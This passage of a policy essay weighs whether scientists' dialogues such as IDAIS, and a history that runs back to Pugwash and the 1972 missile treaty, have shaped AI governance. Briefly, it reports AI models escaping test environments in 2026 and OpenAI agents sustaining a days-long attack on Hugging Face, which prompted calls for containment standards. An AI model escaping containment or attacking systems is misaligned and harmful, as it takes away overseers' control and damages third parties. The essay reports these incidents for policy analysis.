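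This design attracted people whom IDAIS has not. The Singapore contributors included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba, none of which appears on the first four IDAIS signature lists. They also included staff from Huawei and Microsoft, and officials from the British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes, the European Union's AI Office and an Indian ministry. Like IDAIS, Singapore listed no one from the American government.

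A government's invitation probably reassures a company's lawyers, but the subject must have done more to make it easy for employees to contribute. The contributors describe their text as a scientific consensus on research priorities, "not a policy document". They argue that agreeing on research priorities and sharing many of the findings benefits everyone, with little or no loss of competitive advantage. An employee of Meta can support better tests for AI agents without risking a dispute with the company, but supporting compulsory registration of its models would carry that risk.

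Within these limits, the Singapore contributors could be precise. They ask for studies of how much a model increases a would-be attacker's abilities, and for practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, whereas the Beijing line on weapons gives no measure beyond the word "substantially". For open-weight models, which they estimate are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, they want methods that remove dangerous knowledge and tests to confirm that nobody can easily train it back in. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access its task requires.

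The contributors write that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability. If they are right, a shortage of research is not the main problem. But the ban on policy prevents them from specifying whether the incentive should be a fine, a licence or a lawsuit. IDAIS participants can recommend policy, and at Ditchley they proposed something close to a licence.

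Governments have an even larger role in the International AI Safety Report, which they requested at the Bletchley summit in 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026, with the British AI Security Institute and Bengio's institute, Mila, providing the secretariat. More than 30 people write the report. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and the next draft goes to companies, civil society groups, senior advisers and a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The nominees give only technical feedback, and the writers keep full discretion over the content, so governments cannot veto a passage.

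The process also includes some of the sceptics whom IDAIS lacks. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, is a senior adviser alongside Hinton, Russell, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. His frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor belongs to the writing group. When a report with sceptics among its advisers and writers treats loss of control as a risk worth studying, it gives governments better evidence that the concern is respectable than a statement from thirty people who already shared it.

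In return, the writers make no policy recommendations. They want to help officials understand what they call the "evidence dilemma", but they leave officials to resolve it. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Officials also cannot cite the report as the opinion of any famous contributor, because a disclaimer states that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, the writers, the advisers or the governments behind it.

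Thorough review is slow as well. Planning for the second edition began in February 2025, a year before publication, whereas an IDAIS group can agree on a statement in two or three days. In the February 2026 text, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. Five months later, OpenAI's agents kept up their attack on Hugging Face for several days. The two are not directly comparable, because a single attack does not show how reliable the agents were, but an official relying on the February text would have been poorly prepared for what happened in July.

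A mandate also does not guarantee lasting support from the governments that matter most. Bengio and colleagues list China, but not the United States, among the countries nominating panel members.

For a minister who doubts that extreme AI risk is real, the report is more useful than anything IDAIS has produced, because people with different views had a chance to correct it. A minister who accepts the risk and wants to know what to do needs advice from someone who is free to make recommendations. The weakness of IDAIS is that ministers have no obligation to listen to it.

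### Open letters and the deadline of 2026

Open letters allow the same freedom to make recommendations without a meeting. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced it that day at a high-level United Nations meeting in New York. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) reports initial support from more than 200 individuals and 70 organisations. By 2026, more than 300 individuals and 90 organisations supported the call.

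The signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They did not specify the lines. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines say that scientists and diplomats will have to define them together. Their examples are several prohibitions similar to those agreed in Beijing, and bans on autonomous weapons that kill without human control, on mass surveillance, and on AI systems that pass themselves off as human.

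Leaving the lines open allowed very different people to sign. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Kate Crawford, a scholar best known for work on the present harms of AI; and the actor Stephen Fry. The Chinese developer Zhipu signed as an organisation, under its international name Z.ai. No company has signed an IDAIS statement that way. But the signatories may have had different dangers in mind, such as killer robots or self-improving software, so a diplomat can't tell from their signatures which ban to propose first.

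The organisers have since tried to narrow the choice through six workshops, held in five countries over six months with officials, company researchers and others. They report that the same six areas came up independently each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. "Independently" may be too strong, since the same campaign convened all the workshops, but six areas are at least a workable agenda. Violations in each area still have to be defined.

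By early December 2026 there was no public sign of the agreement, and the end-of-year deadline will almost certainly pass without one. Even if the organisers' own plan had succeeded, governments would only have been starting to negotiate by the date the Call set for having enforceable rules in place. The organisers hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February, and that the United Nations dialogue in Geneva in July would produce a fuller set. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would consider a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing states would launch talks on a treaty.

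There is no public sign of these smaller steps either. The organisers' account of their progress mentions a workshop they held during the Indian summit but no endorsement by states. They had also hoped that the UN scientific panel would publish a brief on clear and verifiable red lines. Ressa and Bengio had both asked for red lines by signing the Call, but as the panel's co-chairs they kept policy recommendations out of its first report. Their case shows how an official mandate can limit what people recommend.

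Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* predicted at the launch that the Call would lead to little concrete governance, mainly because of American opposition. It cited the Trump administration's complaint that many international efforts on AI had advocated "burdensome regulations". Better-defined lines would not have removed that opposition, but they would have given willing governments a text to start from. The organisers are still putting one together.

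The scientists' letter of 13 October 2026, a response to that year's escapes from test environments, had a narrower subject and more exact demands. The signatories wanted developers to isolate models capable of cyberattacks and accept independent oversight. They also proposed an international body that would set containment standards, keep a register of serious incidents and eventually publish it. David Lie, a Toronto professor who signed the letter, said the group drafted it after talking to people in both AI and computer security (Riehl 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

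They attracted about 400 signatures from 34 countries, more than the Global Call has from individuals. The numbers are not strictly comparable, because the Global Call admits only people of "significant standing or achievement". Still, precision evidently doesn't have to deter signatories when the subject is narrow and the incidents are well known. A letter that was equally precise about all six of the Global Call's areas would probably lose supporters with each area.

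The well-known scientist Yann LeCun did not sign the letter. Reuters reported in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) that he regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures, not as evidence of existential risk. That view is compatible with much of the letter, since containment standards are a normal remedy for engineering failures. He may have objected to the international body or to being associated with the other signatories.

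Letters are quick and cheap, and nobody has to travel or get a visa. However, most signatories see only a finished text, which they can accept or reject. They don't hear a colleague from a rival country explain why a clause would be impossible at home, and the organisers don't learn whether an American and a Chinese scientist understand "independent oversight" in the same way. IDAIS participants can discover such differences in discussion, though its public statements include only the points on which they agreed.

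### The same names on different texts

All four IDAIS conveners sat on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore exchange, contributed to the International AI Safety Report and signed the Global Call. At least eight of the Singapore committee's 14 members have signed an IDAIS statement. At least a dozen of the roughly 65 people named on the Global Call's website have also signed one, including Hinton, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Mary Robinson. The Rome Declaration drew more on peace laureates, but Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, signed both it and the Global Call.

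Hinton and Bengio have signed so many letters that Transformer counted them among "the usual suspects" in September 2025. Both also signed the October 2026 letter. A month earlier, more than 100 AI experts had published another letter, on independent oversight of AI companies (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*).

A government learns nothing new about Bengio's views when he signs another statement. Agreement between two documents is also weaker evidence when the same people worked on both. In April 2026 the IDAIS signatories in London proposed giving defenders early access to models that can find software flaws. In May the Singapore contributors gave priority to tools that favour defenders and help them fix flaws faster. Both proposals may be right, but officials should not treat the second as independent confirmation of the first.

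Because of the overlap, participants who know both the research agenda and the policy demands can notice when a demand depends on a test that does not yet exist. Chinese and Western scientists also meet several times a year in different settings, so they get to know each other better than one annual dialogue would allow. But the overlap makes the whole effort depend on a small group, and critics who discredit one or two members can damage every document that carries their names.

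An initiative gains weight from participants who are new or who had the power to object. Narayanan's part in the International AI Safety Report is stronger evidence than Russell's, because nobody would have predicted Narayanan's support. The October letter would add more than 340 new names even if all 58 signatories of the first four IDAIS statements had also signed it. Many of the newcomers may know little about loss of control, but a computer security specialist is well placed to judge whether a developer has isolated a model properly.

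## What influence can be shown, then and now

Well-known scientists can get a government's attention, but showing that they changed what it did is much harder. A scientists' meeting may have had no effect on a treaty that followed it, because the events that alarm scientists usually alarm officials too. To credit the meeting, a historian has to show that the government would have acted differently, or later, without it.

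Four kinds of evidence can support such a claim. From weakest to strongest, they are:

- similar wording, when a law or a leader's speech resembles an earlier statement by the scientists
- shared authorship, when someone who attended the meeting later helps to write the policy
- official testimony, when someone who took part in the decision names the meeting as a cause
- a documented change, when government archives show officials planning one thing, hearing the scientists' argument and then choosing another

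Similar texts may draw on a common source, an adviser may have held the same views before the meeting, and a retired official may give the meeting too much credit or misremember what happened. Dates are a useful check because a meeting cannot have caused an earlier measure.

Scientists can also influence the climate of opinion in which governments make policy, without changing any particular decision. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, think Pugwash arguably had this indirect influence and may also have had a direct one. They are cautious because many relevant papers are still classified and an informal channel leaves few traces.

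### Prizes and self-assessments

The best-known tribute to Pugwash is the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, which it shared with Rotblat. The Nobel Committee cited their "efforts to diminish the part played by nuclear arms in international politics", but it could honour those efforts without establishing which decisions they changed. Kraft and Sachse mention two earlier, unsuccessful nominations in the 1960s. In the same decade, heads of state began sending messages of support for the opening of the annual conference.

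In September 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, a Pugwash participant and a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, drafted a report on fifteen years of Pugwash for the academy's leadership. According to Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, Millionshchikov traced six agreements to Pugwash proposals: the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the treaty that keeps nuclear weapons off the seabed, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the SALT I agreement on offensive missiles.

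The archival report gives a participant's opinion and does not document a changed decision. He wrote it for the institution that the Soviet scientists answered to, so he had good reason to be generous. Counting treaties also overstates what they achieved. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, cites Soviet defectors in its report *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* who said their leaders suspected the biological weapons treaty was an American trick. The Soviet Union then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

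Mikhail Gorbachev's testimony carries more weight because he made the decisions himself. He told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons, according to a literature review summarised in Karnofsky's *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (2019) for Open Philanthropy, a large American funder. But Gorbachev was being gracious to the head of Pugwash, and the advisers he had in mind did much more than attend conferences. Opinion on the 1980s remains divided. Even according to the publisher's description of Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, the standard book on the subject, many observers think the scientists and physicians had negligible influence and give the Reagan administration sole credit for ending the Cold War.

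### The missile treaty of 1972

Historians have studied the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty more closely than any other case. The treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two sites each for missiles that destroy incoming nuclear missiles. One site could protect the capital and the other a launch site for long-range missiles, so neither country could protect its whole territory. They reduced the limit to one site each in 1974, and the treaty stayed in force until the United States withdrew in 2002.

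*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Rani Martin's case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives two reasons that persuaded American scientists to support restricting a purely defensive weapon. One is that defences speed up the arms race. Suppose a country believes it can deter an attack only if 100 of its warheads would get through, and its rival builds a shield that can stop 200. The simplest and cheapest response is to build 200 more warheads. Both countries have then spent a great deal of money without becoming safer.

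The other reason is that if two countries have shields and each fears an attack in a crisis, each has a reason to fire first. The country that strikes first destroys many of its rival's missiles on the ground, and a shield that would fail against a full attack might cope with the weaker reply.

American scientists had developed these arguments at home and used Pugwash to win over their Soviet colleagues. The case is therefore evidence that unofficial talks can spread existing ideas, but not that they produce new ones.

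The Soviet scientists needed persuading. Soviet military planners still wanted to be able to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent, and missile defences would help them do that. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the American position, but later that year, after more informal meetings with Americans, he was more sympathetic. Two American scientists who met him both before and after credited those meetings with the change.

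Martin considers this strong evidence that participants changed their minds. It mostly concerns one man and comes from people who had wanted to convince him, but there is some support from the Soviet side. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* describes a later letter in which Soviet scientists recalled that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet physicists that missile defence was futile and counterproductive. According to the letter, this happened in the late 1960s, a few years after the 1964 meetings.

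Persuading scientists was not enough to persuade the Soviet leadership. In 1967 the British foreign secretary warned the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that defensive weapons would lead to more offensive ones and give "a further dangerous twist" to the arms spiral. Kosygin replied that he fully understood the technicalities and the cost, according to a British record of the talks in the National Security Archive (1967). In June he met President Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, where the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained over lunch why missile defences were destabilising. A caption in the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused" by the explanation.

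Kosygin, the Soviet premier, was still resisting three years after the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation had begun to change his mind. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* recorded that Kosygin was "still shocked" by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. He thought this a commercial approach to the problem. He also refused to hold talks that seemed to cover only defensive systems, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

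Soviet officials were divided. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence while a military official in the same delegation opposed them, and political leaders learned of the dispute. In a conversation preserved by the National Security Archive, a Soviet diplomat told an American after the Glassboro summit that his government had debated the question at length. He complained that opponents of an agreement, whom the American took to be the military, could raise technical points that no diplomat could dispute.

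This complaint suggests how scientists could have helped, since a physicist can answer a general's claims about radar, but it does not prove that any did. The diplomat also said he had found a private talk with McNamara much more convincing than the lunchtime presentation. American officials were therefore making the same case to Soviet officials directly.

By the time the treaty was signed in 1972, the Soviet government was making the Americans' argument in public and in private. Evangelista concludes that people who believed the argument had explained it to the leadership. The scientists had the necessary access, since some knew senior politicians personally and others worked under scientists whom the leaders respected. Soviet officials also attended a meeting of the Soviet–American study group in December 1967. But there is very little evidence that scientists appealed to the leaders directly,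 and Soviet negotiators may have borrowed the American vocabulary simply to show that they were ready to bargain.

The Soviet change of policy has several other possible causes. The leaders wanted an arms control success to improve relations with Washington. They may have concluded that effective defences were impossible to build, in which case they gave up very little. Evangelista adds the cost of the arms race, fear of nuclear war among people who remembered the Second World War, and the rough equality of the two arsenals. Experience had also given the Soviets reason to worry about starting another round of the arms race. *NAC ABM Briefing* (March 1967), a Western paper, notes that earlier Soviet boasts about missiles had provoked an American build-up that left the Soviet Union relatively weaker.

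These causes could easily have worked together. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements usually serve several purposes, and that supporters of the missile treaty used it to pursue disarmament, stability and national advantage at once. A Soviet general who thought missile defense was useless and a physicist who thought it was dangerous could both accept a limit on it.

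Martin considers two accounts about equally likely. In one, Soviet leaders had lost faith in the technology and would have accepted limits anyway. In the other, which Evangelista favours, many leaders still believed in it, and the scientists' warnings were crucial. This is a fair reading of poor evidence, but, as a reader of the case study objected, it does not support Martin's conclusion that the case proves Track II diplomacy can have "very large effects". The chance that Pugwash was decisive is probably well below one half, because even in Evangelista's account McNamara and others might have persuaded the leaders without the scientists.

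There is good testimony that Pugwash changed the minds of some Soviet scientists, and weaker testimony that it changed the Soviet decision. Karnofsky reports that people closely involved in the negotiations credited the conferences, but nobody has published a Soviet document showing that the leaders changed course because of the conferences.

The treaty also achieved less than its fame suggests. Martin thinks it did little to slow the arms race directly, because the Soviet stockpile kept growing and neither country had near-term plans for a shield against a full attack. Its main benefit was political, since it made later talks easier and, together with the agreement on offensive missiles, was the first bilateral arms control deal between the two powers. The offensive limits may have mattered more, and Martin doubts that Pugwash had much to do with them, although Millionshchikov put them on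 his list.

### The test ban of 1963

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned all nuclear tests except underground ones. Pugwash is connected to the treaty through the "black box" proposal of September 1962 for sealed seismic stations. According to Founders Pledge, both Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, and Glenn Seaborg, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, credited Pugwash with a breakthrough. This is testimony from officials, although Wiesner had taken part in the conferences himself.

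However, the negotiators never used the black boxes. The scientists had designed them to detect underground explosions, and the treaty left underground tests legal. At most, the proposal kept a deadlocked negotiation moving. The treaty's main causes were more likely the Cuban missile crisis, which began the month after the scientists made their proposal, and years of public alarm about radioactive fallout.

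Pugwash had a small part in that alarm. Kraft and colleagues call it a key early forum for scientists to discuss fallout's effects on human health, and they think these exchanges contributed to a new understanding of the danger. Pugwash plausibly influenced the climate of opinion in this way, but nobody can separate its influence from that of newspapers, protest movements and the fallout itself.

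### IDAIS requests and later policy

IDAIS has made four requests that are specific enough to compare with what governments and companies have done.

| Request | First made | Comparable measures |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of models | October 2023 | Chinese rules on generative AI, August 2023; US executive order, October 2023 (revoked January 2025); EU AI Act, 2024 |
| Testing before release | October 2023 | The same Chinese rules and US order; US government agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 |
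| Red lines | October 2023; list in March 2024 | Company commitments at the Seoul AI summit, May 2024; risk framework of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025 |
| Incident reporting | October 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024; California's SB 53, 2025; US proposal to China for an alert system, September 2026 |

The Ditchley statement came too late to have had much influence on registration rules. Since August 2023, China has required providers of generative AI services that could sway public opinion to file their algorithms with the authorities and undergo a security assessment. On 30 October 2023, the day before the statement was published, President Joe Biden signed an order requiring developers to report very large training runs. The European Union had been working on its AI Act since 2021. The scientists were endorsing an idea that governments were already putting into practice, sometimes for other reasons,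 as with the Chinese rules, which are largely about controlling content.

The Chinese rules and Biden's order also dealt with pre-release testing before IDAIS had published anything. Bessent's plan to discuss such testing with China matches what IDAIS participants had long wanted, but only similar wording links the two. The United States had arranged to test some companies' models as early as 2024, so he didn't need IDAIS to suggest it.

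The case that the dialogues had influence is stronger for red lines. Two months after the Beijing meeting, 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. One was Zhipu, whose leaders have signed IDAIS statements. The chief executive of Concordia AI, which co-wrote the Shanghai AI Laboratory's later risk framework, is also a signatory.

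This is evidence of shared authorship, but it concerns companies and a laboratory, not governments. The measures have another likely origin in the policy with capability thresholds that Anthropic published in September 2023, before the first IDAIS meeting. Other Western developers followed, and the British and South Korean governments then organised the Seoul commitments. There is no public sign that any government has adopted the Beijing list. The American and Chinese leaders have agreed on only one red line, human control over nuclear weapons, and it was not on that list.

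For incident reporting, the closest match is the alert system that Bessent proposed to China in September 2026. It resembles the Venice plan for emergencies and SAIF's work on communication channels, but here too the only evidence of a link is similar wording, and the serious incidents of that summer are enough to explain the proposal. The European and Californian laws require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, and legislators had debated such duties for years.

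### Chinese speeches as evidence

Chinese leaders have used language even closer to the IDAIS statements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that campaigns against the development of superhuman AI, collects examples in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which includes only encouraging quotations. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to keep AI under human control. The Venice signatories had asked for much the same in September 2024.

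However, Xi's speech was new mainly because of who gave it. China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, had already used this language in July 2023, three months before the Ditchley meeting. He asked the Security Council for "effective risk warning and response mechanisms" and said that people must be able to press the stop button at critical moments. China's foreign ministry dates its Global AI Governance Initiative, which supports talks on an international institution for AI, to 20 October 2023, the last day of the Ditchley meeting.

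Chinese scientists may well have influenced their government without IDAIS. Zeng Yi warned the Security Council about human extinction in the same month as the ambassador's speech, and Xue Lan was advising the state before the dialogues began. IDAIS may have strengthened their position by showing that eminent Western scientists agreed with them. That would be a real contribution, but very hard for outsiders to detect, because advisers who persuade officials in Beijing have no reason to say publicly which meeting helped.

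A government can also adopt scientists' language for its own purposes. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) warns that policymakers may co-opt or reframe independent expertise. It cites the Beijing meeting as evidence that dialogue can continue despite political rivalry, and argues that the value of such exchanges depends on how their findings reach policy.

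The only public testimony that IDAIS has affected policy comes from a convener, Ya-Qin Zhang, who said that many governments had used the statements as references. Millionshchikov's 1972 report was similar, but it named the treaties. There is no public record of an official citing an IDAIS meeting as the reason for a decision. For now, the evidence consists of similar wording and, in the case of red lines, some shared authorship.

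### A few big wins

Funders know that most meetings will have no measurable result. Founders Pledge has supported several unofficial dialogues between the United States and China, and it recommended FAR.AI to donors when that organisation was responsible for IDAIS. It estimates that a session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000, which is very little compared with the government spending on defence and technology that a good idea from a dialogue might redirect. Foreign donors also have few other ways to influence policy in China, where funding a local campaign may be illegal or unwise.

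Founders Pledge, a charity, describes seven ways in which such meetings might reduce risk. Participants can correct each other's mistakes about what the other country intends. They can do technical work that diplomats lack the time or knowledge to do, which the charity calls a "diplomatic subsidy". They can also keep discussing a subject while a government with no interest in it is in power. Founders Pledge finds one of the seven most convincing, that dialogues alert busy officials in several countries to a danger they had not considered, and it gives the Beijing statement on red lines as an example. The Chinese speeches of 2023 weaken that example, since officials in Beijing had evidently noticed the danger already.

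The best recent case of influence through unofficial dialogues comes from 2020, when parts of the Chinese military feared that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. According to a former American policymaker whom Founders Pledge interviewed, Chinese officials passed on their concern through such dialogues. It reached the leadership of the US defence department, which called its Chinese counterparts to reassure them. The policymaker is anonymous but worked in the department at the time. The participants in the dialogues only needed to know whom to contact and did not have to persuade anyone.

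Martin explains why a few such cases could justify many fruitless meetings. The effects of policy work are often "fat-tailed", meaning that extreme results are more common than under a bell curve and a few of them account for most of the total effect. When this is true, a donor learns little from the average meeting and has good reason to study the greatest successes.

The reasoning is sound, but it depends on both how valuable a success can be and how often one occurs. Pugwash gives some idea of the value but not of the frequency. If each session costs $200,000 and one in a hundred makes a treaty possible, the treaty costs $20 million, which is a bargain. If only one in ten thousand does, the treaty costs $2 billion. Nobody has counted the dialogues that failed, so the available evidence is compatible with either rate.

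A doctoral student studying the history of arms control raised a related objection in the comments on the case study. If Martin chose Pugwash because it had succeeded, its success cannot show how well such dialogues work in general. Martin replied that the study was meant to show how large the benefits can be, not what a typical dialogue achieves. That is a reasonable defence of the study, but donors must choose among dialogues before they know which will succeed. Even the size of the benefit is uncertain if Pugwash was only one of several causes of the treaty.

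Comparing many dialogues would provide better evidence, but the existing attempts are weak. Founders Pledge cites an analysis of conflict mediation in which official talks were 1.2 times as effective when unofficial talks accompanied them, but gives the result little weight because governments may welcome unofficial talks precisely when a settlement is already likely. The Wilson Center finds that evidence of foundations' success in spreading their ideas is often fragmentary.

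A dialogue may also do serious harm by giving a government false reassurance, spreading exaggerated claims about a rival's weapons or getting in the way of official talks. Martin does not examine these risks. Founders Pledge does, and recommends measures such as debriefing participants and keeping their governments informed, but it can only judge that the benefits often seem to outweigh the risks.

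The studies also depend heavily on one another, so donors who read all of them will see much the same evidence several times. Martin relies mainly on Evangelista, and Founders Pledge uses Evangelista's book as well as the literature review behind Karnofsky's post. Martin's supervisor, Stephen Clare, wrote an earlier Founders Pledge report on the subject.

Karnofsky questions whether today's donors can expect equally good value. In 1963 the American Pugwash group thought it needed $50,000 a year, roughly half a million in 2019 dollars, and it usually had only about half of that. Karnofsky found it hard to imagine an influential series of meetings between top scientists struggling to raise that much today. If other donors would pay for IDAIS anyway, an extra gift achieves less than the cost per session suggests.

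A donor who believes that AI could cause a catastrophe can still justify giving IDAIS a few hundred thousand dollars, even if its chance of success is small. That argument depends mostly on the size of the danger and only slightly on what Pugwash achieved.

### How long influence took

The missile treaty was signed fifteen years after the first Pugwash conference and about eight years after the discussions of 1964. Even the test ban came six years after the first conference. IDAIS had its third anniversary in October 2026. In 1960, three years after its first conference, Pugwash could not claim credit for any of the treaties on Millionshchikov's list.

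Historians needed decades and the opening of Soviet archives to learn what they now know about Pugwash, and Chinese files on AI policy may stay closed for longer. Stronger evidence of IDAIS's influence may already exist where outsiders cannot see it, so the fact that nobody can show IDAIS changed a decision does not mean it failed.

Still, IDAIS faces a harder task in some respects. Martin attributes the Soviet scientists' success to their access to leaders, their frequent contact with the Americans and their government's existing interest in an agreement. In 1967 Moscow was the side that needed persuading, and the scientists had unusually good access there. Evangelista contrasts the Soviet leaders' respect for scientists with the United States, where scientists have to compete with other groups for attention. If Washington is now the more reluctant of the two governments about binding limits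 on AI, IDAIS has its best contacts with the government that needs less persuading.

Evangelista also doubts that the Soviet experience applies neatly to China. He asks whether Chinese scientists have the same privileged access, and whether Chinese leaders could follow their advice against the wishes of the security establishment. In the 1950s, Soviet and American physicists had few places besides Pugwash to discuss nuclear policy together. Chinese and American researchers have many other contacts, so one more meeting adds less, and it is harder to trace an idea back to it.

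AI also leaves less time for dialogues to influence policy. A national missile shield would have taken years to build, so the scientists had most of a decade to make their case. AI developers release new models every few months. The missile treaty came 15 years after the first Pugwash meeting. At the same pace, a treaty resulting from IDAIS, which first met in 2023, would be signed in 2038.
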